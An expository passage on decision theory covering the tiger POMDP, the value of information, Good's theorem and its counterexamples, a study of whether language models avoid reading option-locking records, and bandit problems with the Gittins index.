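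| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The agent now does best by opening a door at a lead of three. Opening at a lead of two, the correct policy in the published version, would lower its score by more than a point per game.

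Discounting accounts for only part of the difference. When the game repeats, every extra listen also delays the next reward, and this delay matters even if the agent counts later points in full. The next table compares the two leads under different assumptions.

| How time counts | Lead of two | Lead of three |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no discounting | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| One game, factor 0.95 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
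| One game, factor 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Repeated game, factor 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Repeated game, factor 0.95 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| Repeated game, no discounting, average per step | 1.08 | 0.98 |

The doors, the tiger and the agent's hearing are the same in every row. "Listen until you are sure enough" is therefore not a complete instruction, because how sure is enough depends on what else the agent could do with its time. (Each new game here is a fresh puzzle. If the agent could learn something in one round that helped in later ones, as it can with slot machines of unknown quality, it would have a further reason to gather information.)

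The rules also don't allow the agent to leave. When hearing is 65% accurate, a lead of five makes opening a door worth about 5.2, but reaching that lead takes about 15 listens on average. In a single undiscounted game, every other lead also produces an average loss of at least about 9.8. An agent that could leave with a payoff of zero should do so before its first listen. The agent in the published game listens because its only alternative is to open a door.

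### The value of information

The value of information is how much an observation raises the expected value of the decision that follows it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, developed the idea for statisticians deciding whether a sample is worth its cost. Ronald Howard gave it a general form in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity, and he asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn it.

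If the clairvoyant reveals the true state, the agent can choose the best action for that state. It does not yet know what the clairvoyant will reveal, so it averages over the possible states using its present beliefs. The value of perfect information is

Σₛ P(s | e) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) · U(a, s)

The two terms differ only in whether the agent chooses after learning the state or before. For an agent that must open a door now, the first term is 10 and the second is −45, so perfect information is worth 55 points.

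Most observations are imperfect, like a listen. The agent then chooses after observing o, with whatever uncertainty remains, and the value of the information is

Σₒ P(o | e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e, o) · U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) · U(a, s)

One listen raises the expected value of opening a door from −45 to −6.5. It is therefore worth 38.5 points to an agent that must open a door straight afterwards, and it costs 1. (Neither formula can give a negative number, for reasons that the case of a record better left unread will explain.)

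Howard pointed out that the value of perfect information about a quantity is an upper limit on the value of any experiment on it. This limit is useful even when no one can get perfect information. If perfect knowledge of some quantity would be worth $1,000, a company can reject a $5,000 study of it, however good the study is.

The figure of 55 depends on the agent having to open a door immediately. If it could spend the turn listening instead, at a cost of 1, it could expect −1 without help, and the clairvoyant would be worth 11. If it could listen for as long as it liked in a single undiscounted game, it could expect 5.2 without help and should pay the clairvoyant no more than 4.8. An agent should pay less for information the better it can find it out for itself. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* similarly notes that the value of knowing whether a used car needs a valve job depends on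 whether buying the car is an option.

### Less uncertainty, same decision

In both formulas, an observation has value only if some possible result would change the agent's best action. Otherwise, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

For example, Jill, the doctor with three drugs, should prescribe drug A, which is worth 6, unless she is more than 96.4% sure which of the other two is the cure. If a study could identify the cure with 90% reliability, she would be only 90% sure whichever drug it indicated. She would still prescribe A, so the study would be worth nothing to her. If the study were 98% reliable, she would prescribe the drug it indicated, for an expected value of 7.8, so the study would be worth 1.8. A perfect study would guarantee her the full 10 and be worth 4.

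Yet the 90% study, which leaves Jill's patient no better off, removes more than half of her uncertainty about which drug is the cure. The usual measure of uncertainty is Claude Shannon's entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Jill's uncertainty falls from 1 bit before the study to 0.47 bits after it.

Howard presented his theory as a response to a shortcoming of Shannon's measure of information. Shannon designed the measure for communication, and it uses only the probabilities of events, not their consequences. If losing all your money on the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, learning of either is equally informative by Shannon's measure.

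Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. With one of Howard's units set at $96,000, the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $96,000, and the rival bid anything from 0 to $192,000. The company's best bid is $120,000, for an expected profit of $27,000. The expected profit would rise to $28,000 if a clairvoyant revealed the cost, or to $54,000 if the clairvoyant revealed the rival bid instead. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then decide whether to win and can bid just below it. Knowing its cost only helps the company avoid contracts that would lose money.

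Knowing both facts would raise the profit to $56,000, so together they are worth $29,000. This is $1,000 more than the sum of their separate values, so a company that valued each fact separately could undervalue the set.

The tiger game has a more extreme case of this. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once on the left and may listen only once more before it must open a door. It should open the right-hand door if the second listen agrees with the first, and it may as well do so if they disagree, since the two doors are then equally good. The second listen therefore has no value, even though it reduces the agent's average uncertainty from 0.61 to 0.40 bits. In the full game, the same second listen is essential to the best policy, because the agent can keep listening after a disagreement. An agent that valued each listen as if it had to open a door straight afterwards would stop listening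 after the first one. For this reason, Kaelbling and colleagues describe choosing actions in a POMDP as something like a value-of-information calculation, but more complex.

### How quickly the calculation grows

A complete plan for a fixed number of steps is a tree that specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. With three actions and two observations, there are 27 such plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and over 14 million for four. When Hahsler and Cassandra solved the four-step tiger game, only nine plans were the best choice for at least one starting belief. Exact methods save work by discarding plans that can never be best, but in some problems an enormous number of plans remain.

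Cassandra and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Kaelbling and colleagues describe experiments suggesting that even their own, faster algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, too few to represent one floor of an office building. They obtained a very good policy for a robot in a hallway with 89 states by using an approximate method instead. Hahsler and Cassandra still reserve exact methods for very small problems, but they report that approximate solvers now handle thousands of states and hundreds of observations.

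Some approximations ignore the value of gathering information, which the tiger game illustrates. Cassandra and colleagues describe one that takes little computation, in which the agent chooses its next action as if all its uncertainty would disappear one step later. This happens to work well in the original tiger game, because listening is the action that puts off opening a door with the smallest loss of points. But suppose the game had a fourth action, waiting in silence, which lost only half a point. The agent would expect to know where the tiger was after the next step whether or not it listened, so it would wait, because waiting lost fewer points. One step later it would know no more than before, so it would keep waiting forever.

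## A record that is better left unread

The agent in the tiger game has a reason not to listen, because it loses a point each time it does. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and the British statistician I. J. Good each proved that, under several assumptions, a free observation never lowers the expected value of the decision that follows it. When one of these assumptions fails, a rational agent may do better not to look, even if looking is free.

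### Why a free look cannot hurt

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem's history. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer considered two probabilities that a horse will win a race, one based only on its jockey and the other on many other facts as well. He asked why a bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967 that deciding with more evidence has at least as high an expected value. Savage had already proved this in 1954, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931. Ramsey proved it in the 1920s, but his note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), did not appear in his lifetime.

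To prove the theorem, suppose an agent with evidence e can observe one of several results o before it acts. Let g(a, o) be the part of action a's expected value that comes from the cases in which the result is o:

g(a, o) = P(o | e) · Σₛ P(s | e, o) · U(a, s)

1. Adding g(a, o) over all the results gives the ordinary expected value of a. An agent that acts now can therefore expect maxₐ Σₒ g(a, o), the maximum of the sums.
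2. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each result, so it can expect Σₒ maxₐ g(a, o), the sum of the maxima.
3. Let a* be the best action without looking. For every result o, the largest g(a, o) is at least g(a*, o), because a* is still available. Adding these up over the results shows that the sum of the maxima is at least the maximum of the sums.

The two are equal only if a* is still at least as good as any other action after every possible result. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) lays out the proof as a table, and the greenhouse controller's choice can be laid out the same way. The temperature drops quickly at dusk on 32% of nights and slowly on the other 68%. Each entry in the table is g(a, o).

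| | Quick drop | Slow drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | −3.2 | −6.8 | −10 |
| Leave the heater off | −6.4 | −1.6 | −8 |
| Better of the two | −3.2 | −1.6 | −4.8 |

The thermometer raises the controller's expected value from −8 to −4.8, because the controller can take the better entry in each column instead of having to choose one row.

Ramsey reached the same conclusion from the shape of a curve. The value of the controller's best action falls from 0 to −10 as the probability of frost rises from 0 to 0.25, and then stays level. The thermometer moves the probability from 0.2 to either 0.5 or 0.06, which average 0.2 when weighted by how often each occurs. The graph of the value never bulges upwards, and on any such curve the weighted average of the heights at two points is never below the height at the points' weighted average.

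None of this guarantees that looking will turn out well. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information, it is better to stay in. Someone who learns that it is not raining should go out, which now has an expected value of 10, but if it is windy they get 6 and would have been better off not knowing. Before they ask whether it is raining, though, they can expect 9.3 from asking and only 8 from not asking. (A later case uses the theorem to explain why a robot may gain by letting a person overrule it.)

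### What the proof takes for granted

Four of the assumptions are easy to state:

- Looking costs nothing, whether in points, time or missed opportunities.
- Looking does not change the world, the available actions or what each action is worth in each state.
- After looking, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected value.
- The agent is certain in advance that it will do so.

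Other assumptions are implicit in the notation. Exactly one result o occurs, and the agent learns which. The probabilities of the states do not depend on the agent's action. The agent has a single probability for each state and ranks actions by their plain average score.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which learning something changes what an action is worth. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography could find out who the villain is before choosing between them. This would spoil the novel, and the reader would then prefer the biography, so it is better to choose without knowing.

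Checking something can also remove an option. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. If the match was 90% likely to be dry, striking it only when needed would have worked nine times in ten. Testing it first shows for certain whether it was dry, but leaves no usable match.

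The agent must also trust its later self. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so the prisoner has no reason to want the experiment. Ulysses has a similar problem. He knows that the rocks are dangerous, but he expects the sirens' song to convince him that they are safe. He therefore arranges not to hear the song, and not to be able to act on it if he does. An agent can count a coming change of belief as learning only if it accepts that whatever probability it later gives a claim will be the right one. Skyrms shows that this condition can replace Bayes' rule in the theorem, even if the agent cannot say in advance what it might learn.

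### A peek into Newcomb's box

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969, a person faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. They may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected them to take only that box, and nothing if she expected them to take both. Suppose her predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make.

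An evidential decision theorist judges an action by how good it would be to learn that they had taken it. Taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so they take one. A causal decision theorist counts only what the action can cause. The $1,000,000 is already either in the box or not, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so they take both.

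Suppose the predictor offers a free peek into the opaque box, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. After peeking, even an evidential decision theorist will take both boxes, because they will know what the opaque box contains. Accepting the offer is therefore evidence that the box is empty, and the expected value of accepting is $101,000. Skyrms points out that an evidential decision theorist will refuse the offer. With these figures, they would pay up to $799,000 to avoid peeking.

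A causal decision theorist takes both boxes anyway, so the peek neither helps nor harms them. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general. Pettigrew reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that supports a version of this claim. Nielsen found that, among theories that evaluate an action by supposing that the agent performs it, the theorem always holds only for a particular kind of causal theory.

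Schwarz disagrees, and offers a case in which a causal decision theorist should also refuse information. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would take if they had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone else offers a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. A person who ignores the note will certainly get the dollar, while one who reads it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The proof fails here because it equates the value of an uninformed choice with the expected value of the best box. If the person thinks each box is equally likely to hold the dollar, that expected value is 50 cents, even though whichever box they choose without the note will contain the dollar.

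In Newcomb's problem, an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance can look inside the opaque box before choosing and lose nothing by it. Suppose the predictor examines the agent function and responds only to how many boxes the agent will take. The policy "look, then take only the opaque box whatever is in it" then has an expected payoff of $900,000, the same as without looking. Looking does harm only if the agent will reconsider after seeing what is in the box.

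### The unmarked clock

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow challenge the assumption that exactly one result occurs. They adapt an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which the hand of an unmarked clock can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A person who looks can locate the hand only to within one position, so if it points to 53, their evidence is that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers two bets at 60 cents each. ODD pays $1 if the position is odd, and EVEN pays $1 if it is even.

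Before looking, the person thinks all 60 positions equally likely. Each bet is worth 50 cents to them, so they buy neither and lose nothing. Suppose they look when the hand is at 53. Two of the three remaining positions are even, so EVEN now seems worth 67 cents. They buy it for 60 cents and lose the money, because 53 is odd. If the hand is at an even position, the same reasoning makes them buy ODD. If they look, they will lose 60 cents wherever the hand is pointing. They can work this out beforehand, so they should not look.

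Good's proof does not cover this case because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. For example, "52, 53 or 54" and "51, 52 or 53" are different evidence, but both are true if the hand is at 52. The harm also depends on the bets. Pettigrew notes that looking would be worthwhile if the bets were on which half of the dial the hand was in.

Someone who knew that their evidence was exactly "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand was at 53, since no other position produces that evidence. The example therefore works only if people cannot always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow admit that this is controversial, but they reply that "look before you leap" is supposed to be obvious, and that an obvious principle should not depend on a disputed theory of perception. They also think a person could act on probabilities without knowing what they were, just as a dog can act rationally on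 a belief without knowing that it has one. In their example, a dog reaches a fork with three paths, smells that its quarry did not take two of them, and runs down the third.

A third objection is that a glance would leave someone more confident in the middle of the range than in the positions on either side. Someone who became 80% sure of 53, with 10% each for 52 and 54, would buy ODD and win. Ahmed and Salow accept this, but show that the bets can still be priced to cause a loss whenever the person gives each neighbouring position more than 25%. Giving them that much could be reasonable for a person whose guesses were right one time in three and never wrong by more than one position.

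The objection about knowing one's evidence is stronger for an artificial agent, because its percepts are definite signals. Suppose a camera outputs "52 to 54" whenever the hand is at 53, and only then. Bayes' rule then identifies the position exactly from that output. If the camera is instead noisy, and equally likely to centre its range on the true position or on either neighbour, the output "52 to 54" leaves all three positions equally likely. In that case EVEN really does win two times in three, and looking gains nearly 7 cents on average. The agent faces a certain loss only if its program updates on the stated range and ignores how the camera produces it.

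Pettigrew describes a similar remedy for people, which the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield proposed. Under it, a person updates on the fact that they received the evidence, not just on its content. Philosophers dispute whether someone who cannot tell what their evidence is could follow this rule.

### Caution and imprecise probabilities

Even when the results do not overlap, an agent may refuse free information if it does not rank actions by their expected value. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) shows this using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which allows rational people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Her formula starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is the expected value. A cautious person might have r(p) = p².

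Suppose this person holds one of 100 lottery tickets and values money in proportion to its amount. A safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket they hold. A risky option pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 for the rest. The risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = $990.10 to them, so they prefer the safe one.

Suppose they can find out whether their number is 11 or below. If it is, the risky option is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and they will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore gives them the same payoffs as choosing the risky option, which they value at $9.90 less than the safe one, so they would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

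Buchak explains this in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) by arguing that evidence always carries some risk of being misleading. For someone who maximises expected value, the chance of helpful evidence makes up for this risk, but for a more cautious person it may not. Ahmed and Salow do not decide whether such caution is rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that the conflict disappears if people can stick to the plan they made before looking, since the lottery player could then learn the number and still take the safe option.

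Bradley and Steele consider agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how many of each are in either urn. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 0.5 and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn could hold any number of black marbles, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3.

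An agent that chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value will now refuse the bet and get 0. It would therefore give up nearly 1 point to avoid learning which urn the coin selected. Bradley and Steele regard giving something up to avoid free evidence as irrational on its face, and they prefer a more permissive rule, which sometimes allows this but never requires it.

### Making the act depend on the answer

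Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a weaker principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, rational agents make their action depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. For example, someone who has to bet on heads or tails could let the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow. They would then have four options: heads in either case, tails in either case, heads only if it rains, and tails only if it rains. These include the two original bets, so the best of the four is at least as good as the better of the original two. The proof requires only a consistent ranking of the options, so the principle also holds for the cautious lottery player.

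Looking is worthwhile when it makes the action depend on the facts. That dependence does not require the agent to learn anything. A computer that could read the clock exactly might place the winning bet without telling its owner where the hand was. A person who glances at the clock does make the bet depend on the hand's position, but in the wrong way. Costello's test shortens his list of options, as also happens in the next example.

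### The dragon head

Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested whether language models notice when reading a record would remove an option they need. Each test is a short story in which the agent may read some records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under the "lock" rule, any change that would contradict what the agent has read fails, whereas under the "info" rule, reading does not block any changes.

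In one story, a troupe will perform a dragon dance only if the dragon head is on the van when it leaves the hall on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the right parade gate. People forget the head seven times in ten, and the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can travel back in time to Saturday morning and carry the head onto the van. Before it travels, it can read a notice that names the right gate. It can also look at a photograph of the hall's storage corner, taken an hour after the van left.

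The notice is worth reading under both rules. An agent that reads only the notice can carry the head to the van and send the troupe to the right gate, so it always succeeds. Without the notice it would have to guess the gate and would succeed half the time.

The photograph is useless under the info rule, because the agent can load the head onto the van whatever the photograph shows. Under the lock rule, looking at the photograph cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%, because seven times in ten it shows the head still on its stand, and the agent can then no longer load the head.

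Reading the record therefore breaks the assumption that looking leaves the available actions unchanged. A planner can handle this without a special rule if the state also includes which changes are still possible. The method from the tiger game then gives looking at the photograph a value of 0.3 and leaving it alone a value of 1.

### Sixty worlds and five models

A model could avoid every trap by reading nothing, so Zhang built 60 worlds in three families. In 30 of them, the agent should leave a trap record, like the photograph, unread. In 15, it must read a key record that locks nothing it needs. In the other 15, the key record locks a fact but is still worth reading. For example, a registration list fixes a lantern's category, but the agent needs to know the category only to send a friend to the right tent.

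Under the lock rule, the best policy succeeds on average in 90% to 96% of cases, depending on the family. Reading nothing succeeds in 66% of cases in the trap worlds and about 50% in the others. Reading everything succeeds in 40% of cases in the trap worlds, 51% where the key record is safe (many of these worlds contain other traps), and 76% where it locks a fact.

The worlds are small enough for a program to solve exactly. For any set of records already read, the program calculates the best achievable chance of success and the chance that would remain after each possible next action. The difference between the two is the regret for that action, so Zhang can separate the harm done by reading from the harm done by choosing badly afterwards.

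Five models played each world 12 times under each condition they faced, for a total of 20,520 episodes. The table gives percentages for the 30 trap worlds. Its last two columns show how often the models read the trap after Zhang added a reminder.

| Model | Success, info rule | Success, lock rule | Trap read, lock rule | Trap read, one reminder | Trap read, reminder on every record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
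| DeepSeek Flash | 94 | 89 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94 | 82 | 28 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 76 | 39 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94 | 67 | 56 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 45 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Best policy | 94 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, and at least 97% of their regret under the lock rule came from the reads. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, is harder to assess because it often failed to give a valid action and did poorly under both rules.

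Haiku, Luna and Sonnet also seem to have understood the lock rule, though they often applied it only after reading a trap record. When the record ruled out a change they needed, Haiku attempted that change only 5% of the time and Luna 2%. Sonnet attempted it 39% of the time, but only when no plan could still succeed, and it nearly always predicted that the attempt would fail.

For example, in one reply to a story about a grandfather's calligraphy scrolls, Haiku calculated that travelling immediately would succeed with probability 0.6. It also noted that the task would fail if a photograph showed the scrolls unframed. The photograph would show them framed with probability 0.3, so reading it first would halve the chance of success. Haiku had the numbers it needed to compare the two options, but it did not compare them, and it read the photograph. DeepSeek Flash made the comparison in the same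 story and travelled at once. Zhang read samples without counting how often each kind of reasoning occurred, and did not record the models' hidden reasoning, so these replies are only examples.

In the worlds with a safe key record, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read that record in 89% to 99% of episodes under the lock rule, but Luna and Sonnet also read a harmful record in about a quarter of those episodes. The models were therefore not simply reading too little or too much.

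It is not clear why Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, read the trap twice as often as Haiku, or why it did so more often under the lock rule than under the info rule. Giving Haiku the same effort setting as Sonnet made little difference. Sonnet wrote less than half as much as Haiku before each action, and replies that led to a trap read tended to be shorter, but Zhang did not control how long the models reasoned. Paraphrasing the lock rule raised Sonnet's rate of trap reads from 56% to 77% and lowered Luna's from 39% to 25%. The percentages therefore do not measure a fixed tendency in each model, though every model's regret was still higher under the paraphrased rule than when reading was harmless.

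### What the reminders changed

Zhang first added a one-sentence reminder to the lock rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible. The reminder follows from the rule and does not identify any record, but it removed about a third of Luna's trap reads and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Zhang then placed the same reminder under every record, including the harmless ones, and this removed nearly all the trap reads. The three models still read the records they needed in at least 95% of episodes.

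Notes that named the exact fact each record would lock worked no better than the general reminder. With these notes, Haiku read the trap in 4% of episodes, Luna in 12% and Sonnet in none, and the differences from the general reminder were too small to be reliable. These three models could evidently work out what a record would lock once they were prompted to consider it. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from the general reminders, and with the specific notes it read the trap more often, in 81% of episodes.

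Zhang did not test putting the reminder on every record in the worlds where a record is worth reading despite what it locks, so doing this might make models too cautious there. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of repeating the reminder from that of placing it beside each choice.

No human has checked the worlds. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted them under Zhang's direction, and fresh runs of the same model then solved them from the text alone. All 420 solutions matched the exact solver's, which is good evidence that the stories are clear to a language model. But two of the five models tested were also Claude models, and people might read some of the stories differently.

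The time-travel rule also explicitly states the downside of reading, which real tasks rarely do. An agent may get no warning that opening a message will send its author a read receipt, or that a laboratory test will use up the only sample. The study therefore cannot show how often agents make such mistakes in real work. Zhang suggests that a warning might work better in the description of each tool than in an agent's general instructions, but has not tested this. In a separate benchmark by Kovalenko and Redchych, adding hints about side effects to the documentation of software functions had no measurable effect.

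## Choosing between slot machines of unknown quality

In the tiger game, listening gives the agent information but no reward. In a bandit problem, every action can give both. The agent faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and may not know how often each one pays. At each step it plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. It can exploit by playing the machine that looks best so far, or explore by playing a machine partly to find out whether it is worth playing more later.

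Clinical trials have the same structure, with each treatment as a machine and each patient as a pull (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015, *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*). The doctor wants to cure the present patient and also to learn what to give the next one. The slot machine problem had a reputation for being hopeless. The statistician Peter Whittle told a story that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War, until someone suggested dropping it over Germany "as the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage" (quoted in Wang, 2023, *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*).

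### Three pulls or four

Suppose a win on either of two machines pays 1. A pull of the safe machine wins with a known probability of 0.6. The other machine's probability of winning is unknown, and is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With this prior, Bayes' rule implies that after s wins and f losses on the unknown machine, its next pull wins with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

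The agent has a fixed number of pulls and does not discount later rewards. Playing the safe machine teaches it nothing, so once it has a good reason to switch to that machine, it has no reason to switch back. Before each pull, it therefore compares playing the unknown machine now and continuing as well as possible with playing the safe machine for all the remaining pulls. The table is filled in backwards, starting from the last pull, when the agent plays whichever machine gives it the better chance of winning.

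| Pulls left | Unknown machine's record | Value of playing it now | Value of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one win | 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.37 | 1.2 |
| 2 | one loss | 1/3 + 0.6 = 0.93 | 1.2 |
| 3 | none | 1/2 + 1/2 × 1.37 + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 2 | two wins | 3/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | one win, one loss | 1/2 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | one win | 2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.07 | 1.8 |
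| 3 | one loss | 1/3 + 1.2 = 1.53 | 1.8 |
| 4 | none | 1/2 + 1/2 × 2.07 + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.43 | 2.4 |

With three pulls left, the safe machine is the better first choice, with an expected total of 1.80 against 1.78 for the unknown machine. With four left, the unknown machine is better, by 2.43 to 2.40, although its average is still only 0.5. In both cases, the agent expects 0.1 less on the first pull from the unknown machine than from the safe one. If that pull wins, the agent can expect 0.17 more than the safe machine would give over the two remaining pulls, or 0.27 more over three. A win comes half the time, so the expected gain on later pulls is about 0.08 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, and only the second is larger than the 0.1 lost on the first pull.

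### The Gittins index

This method becomes slow with several unknown machines, because the agent has to consider every combination of their records. With three machines, a discount factor of 0.9 and a cut-off after 100 pulls, the agent would have to compute about 1.1 billion values, according to a formula from Villar and colleagues. In 1974 Gittins and Jones published a way to avoid this for an agent that plays forever and discounts future rewards. The agent scores each machine separately and plays the one with the highest score. This score is now called the Gittins index. Computing it takes fewer than 5,000 values with the same cut-off, however many machines there are.

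*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the index by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Suppose an agent can play an uncertain machine and can switch at any time to a safe one that pays a fixed amount per pull. The agent should try the uncertain machine if the safe one pays very little, but not if it pays a lot. The index is the payment at which the two choices are equally good. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the same number as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing.

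As a formula, with rᵢ for the payout of the i-th further pull, counting from zero, the index is

G = max over τ of E[Σ γⁱ rᵢ] / E[Σ γⁱ]

Here τ is a rule for when to stop playing, which must allow at least one pull, and both sums run over the pulls made before stopping. The index is the best average payout per discounted pull that any stopping rule can achieve. For example, take the unknown machine with γ = 0.9 and the rule "stop if the first pull loses, otherwise never stop". The expected discounted payout is 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 2/3 = 3.5, and the expected discounted number of pulls is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The ratio is about 0.64, so the index is at least that high, and the agent should try this machine before one that pays 0.6.

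A patient agent should value an untested machine even more. At a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues put the index of the unknown machine at 0.87, of which 0.37 is the value of what the agent may learn. At the same discount factor, a machine with one win and two losses has an index of 0.673, while one with five wins and five losses has an index of 0.650. The agent should play the first, even though it is less likely to win on the next pull (0.4 versus 0.5).

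Richard Weber's proof of 1992, one of several that Villar and colleagues recommend, shows why a separate score for each machine is enough:

1. Suppose the casino charges a fee for every pull of a machine and sets it at the machine's index. By the definition of the index, the agent can then break even on that machine at best.
2. Whenever bad results push the index below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match. It never raises a fee. Each machine's fees can therefore only fall, and they depend on that machine's own results and not on when the agent plays it.
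3. Under any policy, the agent's expected winnings are at most the fees it expects to pay.
4. Because later payments count for less, the total of the fees is largest if the agent always pays the highest fee on offer. An agent that follows the index does this. It also never leaves a machine that has become better than its fee, so its expected winnings equal its fees. No other policy can win more.

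The argument assumes that the machines are independent, that they do not change while the agent plays elsewhere, and that future rewards are discounted by a constant factor. (Wang proves that a weaker condition than independence is enough.) With a fixed number of pulls, every machine changes even while the agent ignores it, because fewer pulls remain. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two pulls left and two uncertain machines. An index adapted to the deadline picks the less uncertain machine if its average lead is above 0.082, but the exact calculation requires a lead of 0.116.

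The index also solves some search problems. In one of Scully and Terenin's examples, the agent has already found a prize of 10 and may pay 1 to open either of two boxes before keeping a single prize. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2, box B holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise each is empty. If the agent could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected net gain of 1 against 0.6. But a box's index is the value of the prize in hand at which the agent would be indifferent to opening it, which is 12 for A and 13 for B, so the agent should open B first. If it then opens A only when B is empty, it can expect 11.4 after fees, against 11.3 in the opposite order.

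### When the best policy stops learning

An agent that follows the index may never find out which machine is best. Suppose it discounts by 0.9 and its first pull of the unknown machine loses. Another pull would now win with probability 1/3, so choosing it over the safe machine would lower the expected payout by 0.6 − 0.33 = 0.27. If that pull revealed the machine's exact quality, there is a 16% chance that the agent would find it better than the safe one. Averaged over all possible findings, this knowledge would raise the expected payout of each later pull from 0.6 to 0.621. After discounting, all the later pulls together count as nine, so the knowledge would be worth about 0.19, which is less than 0.27, and a real pull reveals much less. The agent therefore switches to the safe machine and stays there forever, because pulling it reveals nothing about the unknown one.

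If the unknown machine really wins 90% of the time, this happens to one agent in ten. Each of these agents then wins 0.3 less per pull, on average, for good, even though it followed the best policy available to it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would keep playing the unknown machine after one loss, when the index is 0.70, but not after two, when it is 0.57.

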